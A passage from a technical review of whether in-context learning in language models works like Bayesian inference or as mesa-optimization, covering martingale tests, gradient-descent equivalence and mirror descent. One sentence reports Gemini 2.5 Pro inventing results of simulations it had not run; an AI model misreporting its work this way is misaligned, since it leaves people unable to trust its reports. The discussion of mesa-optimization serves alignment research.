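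0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6

which is where it started. The average stays at 0.6 however many tosses the predictor imagines. Statisticians call this the martingale property. For every k,

p(toss n + k is heads | first n tosses) = p(toss n + 1 is heads | first n tosses)

This is reasonable because imagined tosses carry no information about the real coin. If a predictor's probability of heads rose to 0.8 after an imagined head and fell to 0.5 after an imagined tail, it would average 0.68, and the predictor would have become more confident in heads without new evidence.

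Every Bayesian predictor that treats its data as exchangeable has the martingale property, whatever its prior, so a model that clearly violates the property cannot be such a predictor. Aswadi and colleagues' method for recovering priors from small transformers depends on a similar condition.

Passing the test proves much less, because an optimizer can pass it too, even though it was designed for Bayesian predictors. For example, a predictor might count heads as 1 and tails as 0, and move a tenth of the way towards each new result. From 0.6, it moves to 0.64 after a head and 0.54 after a tail, and the average, weighted by its own probabilities, is again 0.6. This predictor is doing gradient descent, with one step per toss on the loss ½(p − x)² at a learning rate of 0.1. Its prediction also depends on the order of the tosses, since a head followed by a tail gives 0.576 and a tail followed by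 a head gives 0.586.

### The martingale test on language models

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion parameters, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They used three kinds of data:

- coin tosses, with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads
- numbers from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of −1, 0 or 1
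- short statements about patients, of whom 70% of those with a symptom had a disease, and 30% of those without it

They gave each model a set of real observations, let it generate many continuations, and checked two consequences of the martingale property. The average result should be the same at every point of the continuation, and each result should be as strongly related to later results as to the next one. To allow for chance, they ran the same procedure on a Bayesian reference model and checked whether the language model's results fell within the reference model's range.

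With 50 real tosses and continuations of 25, most models passed; the main exception was GPT-4, which failed on two of the three coins. Failures were more frequent with continuations of 100 tosses. In the normal-distribution experiment with a mean of −1, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 departed from the Bayesian reference in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on the patient data.

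Falck and colleagues also measured how fast a model's uncertainty about the coin shrank as it saw more tosses. It shrank too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident after only a few tosses. Mistral and the largest GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate. The researchers concluded that their results falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

The failures over long coin continuations are the weakest part of this evidence. As the researchers point out, a model may have a small chance of going off task at each step, and this risk accumulates. If the chance were 1% per toss, 22% of continuations would go wrong within 25 tosses and 63% within 100. Accumulated risk explains less about the other two experiments, where the continuations were only half as long as the real data.

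Falck and colleagues also argue, too strongly, that a model that fails does not follow "any reasonable notion of probabilistic conditioning". A model that predicts one token at a time always defines consistent probabilities for whole sequences, and a failure shows only that those probabilities change with position. The same is true of some Bayesian predictors. For example, a predictor could assume that a coin now lands heads 70% of the time, but assign a 1% chance before each toss to somebody swapping it for a fair coin. It would give heads a probability of 0.698 on the next toss and 0.573 on the hundredth. Text often changes its subject or source partway through, so pretraining could easily produce a prior of this kind. The experiments therefore count against the hypothesis Falck and colleagues set out to test, Bayesian inference that treats the data as exchangeable, but not against Bayesian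 inference in general.

The drift may also be temporary. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B repeatedly answer the same multiple-choice question in one context. The multiple-choice format let them read the exact probability of each answer from the model instead of estimating it from samples. In their main example, Llama's average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. Starting the list of answers with five sampled separately from the model removed most of the drift.

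Simple copying would also produce the levelling off that Kim and colleagues interpret as the model reaching a coherent belief. A model that repeats one of its earlier answers at random gives each answer a probability equal to its share so far, and therefore has the martingale property. Even a coherent belief may be inaccurate. On a test of common sense, the answer that Llama favoured across these repeated sequences was correct for 50% of questions, compared with 78% when it answered each question once in the ordinary way.

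### Demonstrations compared with fine-tuning

Researchers have tested two different claims that in-context learning works like gradient descent. In von Oswald and colleagues' experiments, the forward pass fits a small internal model to the demonstrations. In 2022, Dai and colleagues made the bolder claim that demonstrations affect a language model in much the same way as fine-tuning its weights on them. Their evidence, unlike that from the work on regression, came from ordinary language tasks and models trained only to predict text.

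*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) re-examined that evidence. The main measurement compares each attention layer's output for the query alone, for the query preceded by demonstrations, and for the query alone after fine-tuning on the demonstrations. Subtracting the first output from each of the other two gives the change due to demonstrations and the change due to fine-tuning. The cosine similarity of these two changes is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated.

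Dai and colleagues rescaled the outputs to equal length before subtracting, so the original output did not cancel out. Deutch and colleagues show that two unrelated random changes can have a similarity of 0.25 after this rescaling. Without it, the average similarity over six datasets fell from 0.187 to 0.102 in a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

The comparison was also repeated on an untrained model, which cannot learn in context. The table also includes a measurement of changes in the attention scores.

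| Dataset | Attention outputs: trained / untrained | Attention scores: trained / untrained |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.05 / 0.09 | 0.15 / 0.11 |
| SST-5 | 0.04 / 0.07 | 0.31 / 0.05 |
| MR | 0.17 / 0.18 | 0.14 / 0.16 |
| Subj | 0.06 / 0.06 | 0.25 / 0.17 |
| CB | 0.11 / 0.04 | 0.25 / 0.26 |

On four of the five datasets, the untrained model's attention outputs were at least as similar as the trained model's, so that similarity doesn't come from learned optimization. The evidence from attention scores is less clear, because training raised their similarity considerably on SST-5 and somewhat on Subj.

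The order in which layers compute is another reason to doubt the bolder claim. When fine-tuning updates a layer, the gradient depends on all the layers after it, but in a forward pass a layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. Deutch and colleagues designed a version of gradient descent that respects this limit by training each layer separately to predict the next token. It raised the average similarity from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for attention scores. These values are still low, so a looser correspondence remains possible but poorly supported.

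Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) distinguish two hypotheses in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* Under the weaker hypothesis, some transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent on a given task. Under the stronger one, the equivalence holds for any weights produced by pretraining and for any well-defined task. They argue that the hand-built weights and regression experiments support only the weaker hypothesis. They also acknowledge that the stronger one may be too general, so refuting it does not rule out more limited versions.

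One of their arguments is that the hand-built key and query matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros at the size of LLaMA-7B, whose real matrices are much less sparse. This is weak evidence, because a change of coordinates can make a sparse matrix dense without changing the computation.

Shen and colleagues' direct comparison is more informative. They gave LLaMA-7B up to eight demonstrations from four classification datasets, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. When fine-tuning, they updated either the whole model or only the value matrix of one layer, as a guess at where an internal model might be. They then compared the ten most probable next tokens of the fine-tuned and prompted models. The two had fewer of these tokens in common than the prompted model did across different orderings of the same demonstrations.

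Fine-tuning also needed more demonstrations than prompting to reach similar accuracy. After fine-tuning on eight demonstrations, the model's accuracy was 42% on news topics and 49% on film reviews. It needed 512 to reach 69% and 75%, which the researchers describe as comparable to its accuracy with a few demonstrations in the prompt.

These results are good evidence that putting demonstrations in a prompt is not equivalent to fine-tuning on them. But the overlap measure is very strict. Most pairs of fine-tuned models that differed only in learning rate and training time also had little overlap, so by this standard even two runs of gradient descent with different settings usually aren't equivalent. The comparison also provides little evidence about a small internal model, because Shen and colleagues could not search all the places where one might be.

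### What sensitivity to order rules out

Shen and colleagues also showed LLaMA-7B the same eight news demonstrations in ten different orders and measured how much its output probabilities varied. Full-batch gradient descent would give the same result for every order, because it averages the gradient over all the demonstrations before each step. LLaMA's outputs varied with the order, and they varied more than those of models fine-tuned with stochastic gradient descent or Adam, which can update the weights on a few examples at a time.

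This means that neither full-batch gradient descent nor Bayesian inference that treats the demonstrations as exchangeable can exactly describe LLaMA's behaviour. Shen and colleagues consider sequential variants of gradient descent unlikely too, because these were less sensitive to order than LLaMA. However, a sequential optimizer's sensitivity to order depends on its settings. In the coin example, swapping a head and a tail at the end of the sequence changes the prediction by the square of the learning rate, which is 0.01 at a rate of 0.1 but 0.25 at a rate of 0.5.

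Order effects also come from the transformer's structure. Von Oswald and colleagues analyzed stacked layers that each perform a gradient step. Each position in these layers can use only the data before it, so changing the order of the data changes the result.

Applying both tests to simple coin predictors shows how little they separate the two accounts:

| Predictor | Does the order of past tosses matter? | Does the average prediction drift? |
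|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, one coin of unknown bias | No | No |
| Bayesian, the coin may be swapped | Yes | Yes |
| Gradient descent on all tosses together, run to the minimum | No | No |
| One partial gradient step on all tosses together | No | Yes |
| One gradient step per toss | Yes | No |

Predictions drift under the partial step because it stops short of the observed frequency. After eight heads in ten tosses, a step that goes halfway from 0.5 to 0.8 predicts 0.65. Heads are then rarer among the imagined tosses than among the real ones, which pulls later predictions down. Some versions of each account pass both tests and others fail at least one, so we can use the results to decide which kind of optimizer or Bayesian predictor to look for, but not which account is right.

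Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, ask instead how much order sensitivity costs. They prove that a model's average excess loss over a Bayesian predictor has two parts:

excess loss for a single order = excess loss of the averaged prediction + loss saved by averaging over orders

Suppose the Bayesian probability of heads is 0.5, and a model predicts 0.6 after seeing a set of tosses in one order and 0.4 after seeing them in another. The average of these predictions equals the Bayesian probability, but the model's excess loss is still about 0.03 bits per prediction when it uses a single order. After 256 tosses, the excess loss on the next toss alone was 0.020 bits for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 bits for Qwen2.5-14B, with a small correction to prevent probabilities near zero.

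These models predict coin tosses almost as well as a Bayesian would. But an excess of 0.020 bits still allows an error of about 8 percentage points when the correct probability is 50%, so there could still be noticeable order effects. After 256 tosses, almost any sensible method would also predict close to the observed frequency, so Chlon and colleagues compare the models with non-Bayesian predictors too. They find that the models are closer to the Bayesian one, mostly when there have been few tosses. This is a fairly weak test, because one of the alternatives, the raw frequency, gives zero probability to any outcome that hasn't occurred yet, and another adds one to each count, which is exactly what a Bayesian with a uniform prior does.

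### What a good fit can show

Other researchers test how well a Bayesian model with adjustable parameters describes a language model's behaviour. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, gave sequences of coin flips to several open models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral 7B. All the models initially favoured heads. The models without instruction tuning hardly responded when a coin's bias was described in words, but they did respond when shown flips.

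In one test, the coin changed from 75% heads to 25% heads after 50 flips. A version of Bayesian updating that gradually discounts old flips described the models well, in some cases almost perfectly, while ordinary Bayesian updating did not. The discounting version keeps counts of heads and tails, multiplies both by a number γ below 1 before each flip, and then adds 1 to the appropriate count. It uses the share of heads in these counts as the probability that the next flip is heads. Gupta and colleagues fitted γ separately for each model. They conclude that the models update in a broadly Bayesian way, and that most of their errors come from poor priors.

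But the discounted version is also a form of gradient descent. The two counts eventually add up to about 1/(1 − γ), and from then on each flip x changes the prediction p to

p + (1 − γ)(x − p)

This is a gradient step on ½(p − x)² with a learning rate of 1 − γ. If γ is 0.9, it is the same as the earlier predictor, which moves a tenth of the way towards each result. Even a perfect fit would therefore support both accounts equally.

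Discounting also can't explain every departure from Bayes' rule. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, 100 coin flips one at a time. The predictions moved in the right direction, but small models often moved too little and larger ones often went too far towards 0% or 100%. Discounting old flips makes predictions noisier but doesn't push them past the true frequency on average, since any weighted average of flips from a coin with 75% heads will average 75%. The wording of the prompt may be partly responsible, because Samanta and colleagues asked the models to predict the next flip. Anyone who must name one side should always name the more common one, so the probabilities may partly reflect a choice of answer and not a belief about the coin.

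*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* reports a more demanding fit. Activation steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to push it towards some behaviour. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues made such vectors by subtracting the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on a contrasting set. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers that fit a persona, such as someone who believes that life has no meaning, and varied both the number of examples N and the steering strength m. They described the odds that the next answer would fit the persona with one equation:

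ln(odds) = a × m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the model's initial leaning, a is the effect of steering, and γ (unrelated to the discount above) and α describe how evidence accumulates. On this interpretation, steering changes the prior and examples provide evidence.

If a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the model reaches even odds after 36 examples without steering, because √36 = 6. Steering with strength 1 reduces this to 16 examples, and steering with strength −1 raises it to 64. In the experiments, the researchers fitted the four parameters at some steering strengths and predicted the model's behaviour at others. The predicted and measured probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 over five personas, and the predicted and measured numbers of examples needed for even odds had a correlation of 0.97.

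Predicting the curves at new steering strengths is a better test of the equation than matching an S-shaped curve, which would prove little with four free parameters. The predictions could have failed, because they require the effects of steering and examples to add up without interacting. But the part of the equation that fits the learning curve is not purely Bayesian. If each example carries the same amount of evidence, Bayes' rule gives an α of 0. The researchers introduced α because earlier work had found that evidence accumulates more slowly than that, so a positive α measures a departure from the simple Bayesian model.

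An optimizer could also produce the additive form. In a single gradient step on N similar examples, each example adds the same amount to the model's score, and if steering adds its own amount, the result is this equation with α = 0. The fit shows that a few quantities can predict average behaviour in these tasks, which is useful whatever the mechanism. The fit applies to averages over many prompts and within a limited range of steering strengths, and steering had no clear effect in some other models. Ordinary text is harder to describe this way. *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026) studies how a model's ratings of a story's emotions change from sentence to sentence, and notes that the amount of evidence varies too much with the text for this kind of equation to work easily.

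### Several tasks in one prompt

A model that averages over latent tasks should respond to an ambiguous prompt by spreading its probability over the answers to several tasks. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, tested this by mixing demonstrations of different tasks. One prompt contained, in random order, 20 demonstrations each of giving a country's capital, its continent and its name in capital letters. In all four mixtures tested, GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B gave substantial probability to the answers of at least two tasks, though the shares were often unequal. For example, when the demonstrations contained sums written equally often in digits, English, French and Spanish, Llama-3 gave more probability to answers in digits.

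The researchers compare this to a sum over tasks weighted by their probabilities, but call that an over-simplification. The finding is good evidence that a model can keep several tasks active in one forward pass, instead of retrieving one. The weights are less Bayesian than they seem. If every prompt has a single task, and each demonstration has a 90% chance of following it and a 10% chance of following another, then 12 demonstrations of task A and 8 of task B favour A by 9⁴, or about 6,600 to 1. A Bayesian predictor would therefore almost ignore B.

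Xiong and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on this kind of prompt, with one task at a time. When they mixed two tasks in a prompt, the model's probabilities roughly matched the proportions of the mix, as though it were counting the demonstrations of each task rather than multiplying likelihoods. A Bayesian predictor would do the same if its prior allowed each demonstration to have a different task, but nothing in the training data suggested this. Mixed prompts never occurred in training, so the training loss did not directly constrain the model's predictions for them. The transformer that the researchers constructed to show that such behaviour is possible also works by counting. It checks which task each demonstration fits, averages the results, and uses the averages as weights.

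### Newer models and written reasoning

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested more recent models, including two versions of Gemma 4 and one of Qwen 3.6. In their main task, the prompt describes eight invented classes of protein, with a prior probability for each class and the exact distributions of results for six possible experiments. The model chooses experiments and states its posterior after each result.

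When the models answered without reasoning first, their stated posteriors soon moved far from the correct ones, even in a version with a simple exact solution. The newer models often identified the most likely class but gave it too much or too little probability. After the last experiment, every model gave the true class at least 30 percentage points less probability than a Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments. When the models could write out their reasoning first, their posteriors became nearly exact, and the remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes. In a harder version without an exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the problem correctly but invented the results of simulations it had not run. Once it could execute code, it came close to the right answer.

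These results concern a different ability from the one tested in the coin and label experiments. A model that reasons in writing applies Bayes' rule over many forward passes, so its success is only weak evidence about what happens inside a single pass. The failures without reasoning are more relevant, but they also depend on explicit calculation with stated probabilities. A model might use demonstrations in a nearly Bayesian way and still be unable to state its posterior. The order and martingale tests avoid this problem because they need only a model's next-token probabilities, and researchers could run them on Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 with reasoning turned off.

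## Do the inference accounts undercut the mesa-optimization reading?

The tests on language models ruled out particular optimizers and particular Bayesian predictors, but not all of either kind. These results leave the choice between inference and optimization unsettled only if the two are rival answers to the same question. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) presents them as rivals, describing "two competing theories" without adopting either. In the first, in-context learning is a set of pattern-matching heuristics from training, and task inference is one version of this theory. In the second, in-context learning is mesa-optimization.

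The most direct challenge to the mesa-optimization reading is the claim that in-context learning is retrieval and involves no optimization. But the inference and optimization accounts could be related in other ways. Bayes' rule might describe what a model computes, and gradient descent might describe how it does so. Models might retrieve under some conditions and learn under others. Or both accounts might idealize a mixture of heuristics that fits neither.

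### If models only retrieve

The argument against the mesa-optimization reading is that demonstrations only select a skill already in the weights, so there is no in-context optimization to explain. Min and colleagues made a similar suggestion, that their models learn no new tasks from a prompt, but this was a claim about learning, not optimization. The argument's premises are that models only retrieve and that retrieval involves no optimization.

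The first premise is false as a general claim. LLaMA-2 models learned to tell apart the writers of private messages, and transformers trained on enough regression tasks solve new ones. Von Oswald and colleagues trained transformers only on dynamical systems, then gave them two regression tasks in succession in one prompt, and the transformers learned both. *Foundational Challenges* lists other abilities that retrieval theories had not explained by 2024, such as learning from interactive feedback.

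The narrower claim that a model does not optimize when it retrieves, as it must to name capital cities, could still be right. That depends on how the model finds the right task. Retrieval could itself meet the 2019 definition of optimization if the model searches its stored tasks, with fit to the demonstrations as the objective.

### Retrieval with and without a search

In *Transformers as Statisticians*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023) constructed transformers that select in each of these ways. In one, which they call post-ICL validation, the transformer splits the demonstrations into two parts, fits several candidate predictors to one part, such as ridge regressions with different penalties, and computes each candidate's loss on the other. Three further layers then output a blend of the candidates whose losses are close to the lowest. The proof for these layers works for any list of predictors,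 so the list could also consist of stored tasks. This mechanism is very close to what the 2019 definition describes, because it has separate candidates, a loss for each and a step that selects by loss.

In their other mechanism, pre-ICL testing, the transformer computes a simple summary of the demonstrations and selects a method based on it, without scoring candidates. For example, a single attention layer can check whether every output is 0 or 1. If so, the transformer runs logistic regression, a method for two-way classification. Otherwise, it runs linear regression.

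The earlier example with stored slopes w = 1 and w = −1 shows how little the outputs reveal about this difference. Each slope's loss is half its summed squared error, which is 2.5 for w = 1 and 22.5 for w = −1. One network could compute both losses and weight the slopes by exp(−loss). But the squared terms are the same for both slopes, so the losses differ by exactly 2Σxy, here 2 × 10 = 20. The Bayesian prediction therefore simplifies to

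prediction = x · tanh(Σxy)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Another network could add up the products and apply this formula. It would give the same answer as the scoring network for every prompt, and it would be exactly Bayesian, without computing the loss of either slope.

Experiments on trained models leave the same ambiguity. Bai and colleagues trained one transformer on regression tasks with two noise levels, 0.1 and 0.5. With 20 demonstrations, it came close to the lowest possible error at both levels, which no single ridge penalty could do. The exact Bayesian predictor for this problem mixes ridge regressions, with weights that depend on the data in a complicated way. Their validation mechanism searches over candidates without using that formula, yet its error provably approaches the Bayesian error as the number of demonstrations and the dimension grow. The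 trained transformer's accuracy is therefore consistent with either such a search or a direct calculation of the Bayesian answer.

### Telling the two kinds of retrieval apart

Interventions on a model's activations could show whether it scores each stored task or relies on a few sums over the examples, provided that it stores enough tasks. With two slopes, these possibilities can't be distinguished, because the difference between the slopes' losses equals 2Σxy. If a model stores a hundred slopes, Σxy and Σx² determine their ranking, so the model could either rely on those two sums or hold a hundred scores.

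A researcher could then worsen the score of the best-fitting slope without changing the others. A model that selects by score should switch to the second-best slope. A model that relies on the two sums has no activation that represents only that slope's score, and changing either sum would alter the fit of many slopes. A researcher could also edit the weights to add a new slope to the stored list. A general procedure for comparing entries should select the new slope as soon as a prompt fits it, whereas a learned mapping from the sums to an answer would need more training.

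A model could retrieve a task by mapping a summary of the prompt directly to it, or by scoring its stored tasks. Finding the hundred losses with a probe would not show which method the model uses. Transplanting a whole task code from one prompt to another would not show this either, because both methods produce a code that would pass the test. The narrower version of the replacement argument holds for the first method but not the second, so it remains open.

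If a model does score its stored tasks, it searches only among options it learned in training. Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits, and choosing one of 64 stored tasks takes six bits. They also note that a tabular model, which learns the output for each input separately, can never be a mesa-optimizer. Retrieval that works like such a table would not meet their definition, however well it performed.

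### Bayes' rule as an optimization problem

The Bayesian and mesa-optimization readings are compatible if inference and optimization describe a model at different levels. Fan (2026) argues for a version of this view in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, in which training pushes a model towards the posterior predictive and gradient steps in the forward pass are one possible way of reaching it. Fan calls the gradient interpretation complementary to the Bayesian one. Von Oswald and colleagues start from optimization, and their Bayesian description of their own learned optimizer also supports this view.

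*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports a more specific hypothesis from earlier work, that small transformers approximate Bayesian inference by gradient descent and larger ones get closer because they can take more steps. This is testable because it predicts that a deeper model's intermediate estimates should approach the Bayesian answer step by step.

The two levels also have an exact mathematical link. Let πᵢ be the prior probability of task i, and let Lᵢ be its loss, the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrations. A predictor has to choose weights qᵢ that sum to 1. Consider the objective

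F(q) = Σ qᵢLᵢ + Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/πᵢ)

The first sum is the expected loss and is low when the weight is on tasks that fit. The second is the KL divergence of the weights from the prior, which penalizes moving away from it. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) includes a short proof that the posterior minimizes this objective. The posterior is q*ᵢ = πᵢ exp(−Lᵢ)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Rearranging F gives

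F(q) = KL(q‖q*) − ln Z

The last term does not depend on q, and the divergence is zero only when q equals q*, so the posterior is the only minimizer. *Generalized Variational Inference* (2019) credits Arnold Zellner with rediscovering this result in 1988, and *Deep Bootstrap for Bayesian Inference* (2022) traces it back to at least 1975.

For the two stored slopes, equal weights give F = (2.5 + 22.5)/2 = 12.5. Putting all the weight on w = 1 lowers the expected loss to 2.5 but adds a penalty of ln 2, for a total of about 3.19. The posterior's total is only about two billionths lower, because the demonstrations make w = 1 nearly certain.

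The penalty matters more when there is less evidence. After the first demonstration, (1, 2), the loss is 0.5 for w = 1 and 4.5 for w = −1. Putting all the weight on w = 1 scores 1.193, while the posterior, which leaves 1.8% on w = −1, scores 1.175. Without the penalty, putting all the weight on the best-fitting task would always minimize the score.

### One step of mirror descent

The posterior is also the result of a single optimization step. Ordinary gradient descent moves to a point that lowers the loss, as estimated from its slope, without going too far in squared distance. Mirror descent replaces squared distance with another measure of divergence, as *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) explains. For probabilities the usual choice is the KL divergence. With step size η, each update chooses the new weights q to minimize

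Σ qᵢgᵢ + (1/η) KL(q‖q_old)

where gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to the weight on task i. If the loss is the expected loss Σ qᵢLᵢ, its slope is simply Lᵢ, and the solution is

qᵢ proportional to q_old,ᵢ × exp(−ηLᵢ)

When the update starts from the prior with step size η = 1, the quantity to minimize and the update are exactly F and Bayes' rule, respectively. *A Tutorial on Distributed (Non-Bayesian) Learning* (2016) derives a similar correspondence for a network of agents that share their beliefs, also with the step size fixed at 1.

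For the stored slopes, a step of size 1 multiplies the odds in favour of w = 1 by e²⁰, and the prediction for x = 3 is almost exactly 3. A step of size 0.1 multiplies the odds by only e² (about 7.4), so the prediction is 2.28. Ten of these smaller steps give the posterior. Further steps overshoot it because they count the same demonstrations again, and in the limit all the weight goes to the best-fitting task. Bayes' rule therefore corresponds to reducing the expected loss by a fixed amount and stopping before the minimum.

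This optimization changes the weights on a list of tasks, whereas the gradient step in von Oswald and colleagues' construction changes the internal model itself. With doubled targets, mirror descent over the two stored slopes would still predict 3, as retrieval did in the earlier comparison, while a gradient step on the slope predicted 6. An optimizer whose variables are weights on stored tasks can therefore be a pure retriever, so showing that a model optimizes does not show that it can learn anything new.

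### A transformer that infers by mirror descent

D'Angelo and Flammarion, in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026), looked for this kind of update in trained networks. In their sequences, each new token depends on just one of the last m tokens, chosen at random. A transition matrix then gives the probabilities of the new token. This matrix is the same for all sequences, so a transformer can store it in its weights. The probabilities of choosing each position, λ₁ to λₘ, are new for every sequence, so the transformer has to infer them from the context.

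The exact Bayesian prediction needs an average over all possible λ that has no simple formula. D'Angelo and Flammarion constructed a three-layer transformer that takes one mirror-descent step instead, starting from equal weights:

1. The first layer estimates, for each token so far, how likely it is that each earlier position produced it.
2. The second layer averages these estimates over the sequence.
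3. The third layer turns the averages into weights with a softmax and applies them to the last m tokens. The read-out step then uses the stored matrix to predict the next token.

The softmax accounts for much of the match with this form of mirror descent, because both exponentiate scores and rescale them to sum to 1.

One step can come close to the exact Bayesian average. Suppose that m = 2 and that, if both positions are equally likely beforehand, the immediately preceding token is the source with probability 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 for three tokens. With the step size from the paper's theory, 1/(m + 1), one step gives that position a weight of 0.77, compared with the exact average of 0.74. Repeating the step until nothing changes gives 1, because every token favours the same position. Here too, an optimizer that ran to the end would do worse than one that stopped early.

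D'Angelo and Flammarion proved that the one-step estimate matches the Bayesian estimate to first order when there is little evidence. The two diverge for longer sequences, so the experiment can distinguish them. The trained three-layer transformers, including ones with standard attention, had almost the same error as the one-step method, both where that method was nearly Bayesian and where it did worse. Their attention patterns also matched the construction, and their first layer had learned something close to the true transition matrix. Five-layer transformers performed about as well as the two-step method, but D'Angelo and Flammarion do not claim that they take two steps.

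This is good evidence for the levels view in one synthetic setting. Bayes' rule gives the best possible prediction, and mirror descent explains how the network's prediction departs from it. In the same forward pass, the network both retrieves the matrix from its weights and fits λ to the context.

Fan's version is harder to test. Fan treats the effect of demonstration order as a deviation of the algorithm from the Bayesian ideal, not as evidence against the ideal. That is reasonable when someone has specified the algorithm and can predict its deviations. Otherwise, any failure to match Bayes' rule can be attributed to an unknown algorithm. Fan's experiments don't help specify the algorithm, because they compare methods for further training Qwen3 models and don't examine the forward pass.

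### Why the equivalence does not make a model an optimizer

The mathematical link shows that inference and optimization are compatible, but it can't establish mesa-optimization, because every posterior minimizes some objective. *Deep Bootstrap for Bayesian Inference* describes choosing a posterior as equivalent to choosing an optimization problem. A printed table of coin-toss predictions minimizes F if its entries are correct, and so does the formula x · tanh(Σxy). The bottle cap example raised the same problem, which is why the 2019 definition concerns internal structure.

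Some papers on in-context learning use a looser definition of mesa-optimization. Zheng and colleagues describe the mesa-optimization hypothesis as the claim that the forward pass is equivalent to optimizing an inner objective. Their one-layer model meets this definition because its output equals that of one gradient step. It is much less clear whether the model meets the 2019 definition, because a single step from zero never evaluates a candidate. Part of the disagreement about whether transformers are mesa-optimizers is therefore about how to define the term.

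We should not read the 2019 definition too strictly either. Hubinger and colleagues count gradient descent in training as an optimizer, even though it uses the slope of the loss and does not need its value, so it would be odd to require a transformer to store a loss value. A better sign of search may be feedback, where the model computes the error in its current estimate and uses it to form the next one. A single step from a fixed starting point has no such loop. In von Oswald and colleagues' many-layer construction, each layer computes the remaining error and corrects the estimate, so the case for calling that construction an optimizer is much stronger. The evidence for this loop in trained transformers is still indirect.

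The levels view makes the mesa-optimization reading compatible with the Bayesian results, but it is not evidence for that reading. A Bayesian predictor may or may not contain an optimizer, and only examining its internal workings can show whether it does.

### Retrieval in some conditions and learning in others

The idea that different conditions produce different mechanisms has the strongest experimental support, at least in small models. Task diversity determines whether a regression transformer memorizes its training tasks or generalizes, and the number of Markov chains in training determines which circuit a network keeps. Zheng and colleagues proved that the starting vector of a sequence can determine whether a layer learns plain gradient descent. *Foundational Challenges* notes that researchers disagree even about which algorithm transformers use for linear regression. Some of this disagreement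 may come from differences in depth, training data and noise.

The conditions can also vary within one model. Bai and colleagues' transformer adjusts to the noise level of each prompt. In their construction, the network fits candidate ridge regressions by gradient descent and then selects among the results. So a model might retrieve a learning procedure and then use it to learn.

It would be a mistake, however, to assume that a model optimizes whenever it learns and does not whenever it retrieves. Each can happen either way:

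| | Direct calculation | Candidates scored or repeatedly corrected |
|---|---|---|
| **Choosing a stored task** | Σxy and tanh for two stored slopes | Selecting stored predictors by their loss |
| **Learning a new task** | Counting transitions in a Markov chain | Correcting an estimate layer by layer towards least squares |

The support for these mechanisms is uneven. Gibson and colleagues traced the counting circuit in trained transformers, but the evidence for layer-by-layer correction comes mostly from probes and matching errors. Both examples of choosing a stored task are hand-built, and trained networks may do something in between, like the pooling circuit for stored Markov chains.

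The task-diversity results don't settle whether in-context learning is mesa-optimization. A model trained below the diversity threshold could still search through its stored tasks, and one trained above it could learn by a direct calculation. The results do show which tasks a model can handle, and therefore where to look for each mechanism.

### Mixtures of heuristics

Perhaps neither account describes what large models do. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues expected something like this of many models. Training a model takes far more computation than running it once, so they thought training would usually do most of the optimization and leave behind a network of highly tuned heuristics. They also speculated that the smallest or shallowest circuit that solves a problem is never a mesa-optimizer. A transformer has a fixed number of layers for each token, which could favour shortcuts worked out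 in advance during training.

Many results from language models fit this description. Models overweight recent demonstrations, do not fully adopt flipped labels, and count the demonstrations of each task when a prompt mixes several. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) accepts that trained models can approximate Bayesian prediction in controlled tasks, but points out that this does not prove they do so for arbitrary natural-language prompts. The evidence for gradient descent has the same limitation.

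Transformers may also build different mechanisms from the same parts. Von Oswald and colleagues note that their trained models pair neighbouring observations, which is exactly the first step of an induction head. A later layer could use the pairs to fit a linear model or to copy what followed the most similar observation, and a large network could do some of both. On their own tasks, copying is a poor substitute for least squares because its errors grow quickly with the number of dimensions, while those of least squares barely change, but copying may often be more useful for predicting text.

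The heuristics view is weak in that almost any irregular result supports it. The idealized accounts, by contrast, have made predictions that could have failed. Least squares reproduced the transformers' brief rise in error on regression prompts, and Feder and Urbanke calculated a Bayesian predictor's failure in advance. To compete with the idealized accounts in small models, a mixture of heuristics would have to predict specific errors like these. It is a sensible default for large language models, where neither idealized account has matched the details of behaviour across tasks. But it doesn't exclude mesa-optimization, since one component of the mixture could be a search.

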